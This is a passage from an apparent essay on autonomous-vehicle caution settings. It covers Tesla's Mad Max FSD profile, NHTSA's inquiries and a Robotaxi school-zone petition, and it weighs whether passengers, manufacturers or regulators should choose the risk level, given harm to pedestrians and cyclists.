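Drivers of some Tesla cars can already choose how assertively the car drives. In October 2025 the company added a profile called Mad Max to Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance system. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* quotes Tesla as saying the profile has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* also describes milder profiles, including Chill and Standard. Ordinary rules about speed and lane changes could produce such profiles without a risk-conditioned policy, but the regulatory question would be the same.

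Some drivers said on social media that cars in this mode could exceed speed limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, contacted Tesla for more information. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that NHTSA also said the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic law. The driver therefore chooses the profile and is responsible for that choice.

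NHTSA had opened a wider investigation of FSD earlier that month, covering about 2.88 million vehicles. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla about four kinds of violation: running red lights, driving on the wrong side or the wrong way, misusing lanes, and breaking the rules at railway crossings. Speeding isn't among them. For each incident, Tesla must supply 33 details, including the software version and the car's speed at the first alert, but not the driving profile. Tesla must also report the miles driven with FSD on, broken down by whether the owner bought the system, subscribed or had a free trial, but not by profile.

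Vehicle logs might show which profile a car was using when it crashed, but nobody can calculate whether Mad Max has a higher rate of violations than Standard without knowing the miles driven in each profile. A regulator would need those mileage figures before setting a requirement for each profile.

Making the driver responsible is also impossible when the car is driverless. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis, a fleet estimated at 1,000 vehicles, speed in active school zones. The agency's notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists four incidents and no crashes, and NHTSA has yet to decide whether to open a full investigation. If a driverless taxi speeds, the obvious party to hold responsible is whoever set its limits.

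### Who should choose

One argument for letting users choose the level of caution is that people reasonably want different levels. A passenger with a neck injury may want a slow, smooth ride, while one on the way to hospital may want to arrive quickly. Human drivers already choose their own style within the law. Caution also has drawbacks, and a regulator who sets a single level would impose them on everybody.

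Giving users a choice of risk level can also let them be more careful. In an unverified complaint to NHTSA, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916*, a Tesla owner objected that a new version of FSD no longer let drivers cap how far the Standard profile could exceed the speed limit.

However, people outside the vehicle bear much of the risk and never agreed to it. Moving the shuttle from α = 0.3 to 0.7 in dry daylight shortens a typical trip by three minutes, so a million trips with one passenger each save 50,000 hours. If those trips average five kilometres, the change also causes about 3.5 more contacts on real streets and about a third of an injury. That is one injury for roughly 140,000 hours saved. Many people might accept that rate if they shared both the benefit and the risk, but here all the injuries fall on pedestrians and cyclists, who save no time.

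Some pedestrians are passengers on other days, and defenders of choice can point this out in reply. But a child who walks to school may never ride the shuttle, and being a passenger on other days doesn't help the person who is hit.

The middle position lets users choose freely among settings that all meet the same limit on harm to others and obey traffic law. This is the most defensible of the three positions because it allows for different preferences about risk without letting someone in a hurry endanger others beyond that limit. The shuttle's requirement takes this form.

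Even with a floor, a passenger's choice of setting affects pedestrians' safety. Settings of 0.3 and 0.7 both meet the requirement, but in dry daylight the shuttle has more than three times as many contacts at 0.7. Harm to pedestrians would therefore more than triple if every trip ran at 0.7 rather than 0.3. The council has to set a limit it could accept if everyone chose the boldest setting. It also has reason to start every trip at the most cautious setting, since many passengers will never change it.

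A better design would separate the choices that mainly affect the passenger from those that affect everyone. A single α can't do this because it applies to delays, discomfort and collisions together, but separate penalty weights can, at least in principle. With inputs like those in GIGAFLOW, the manufacturer could fix the collision and red-light weights and let passengers adjust only the weight on uncomfortable acceleration. The manufacturer would still have to test the combinations of weights, because a car that avoids hard braking to keep passengers comfortable may brake too late for a cyclist.
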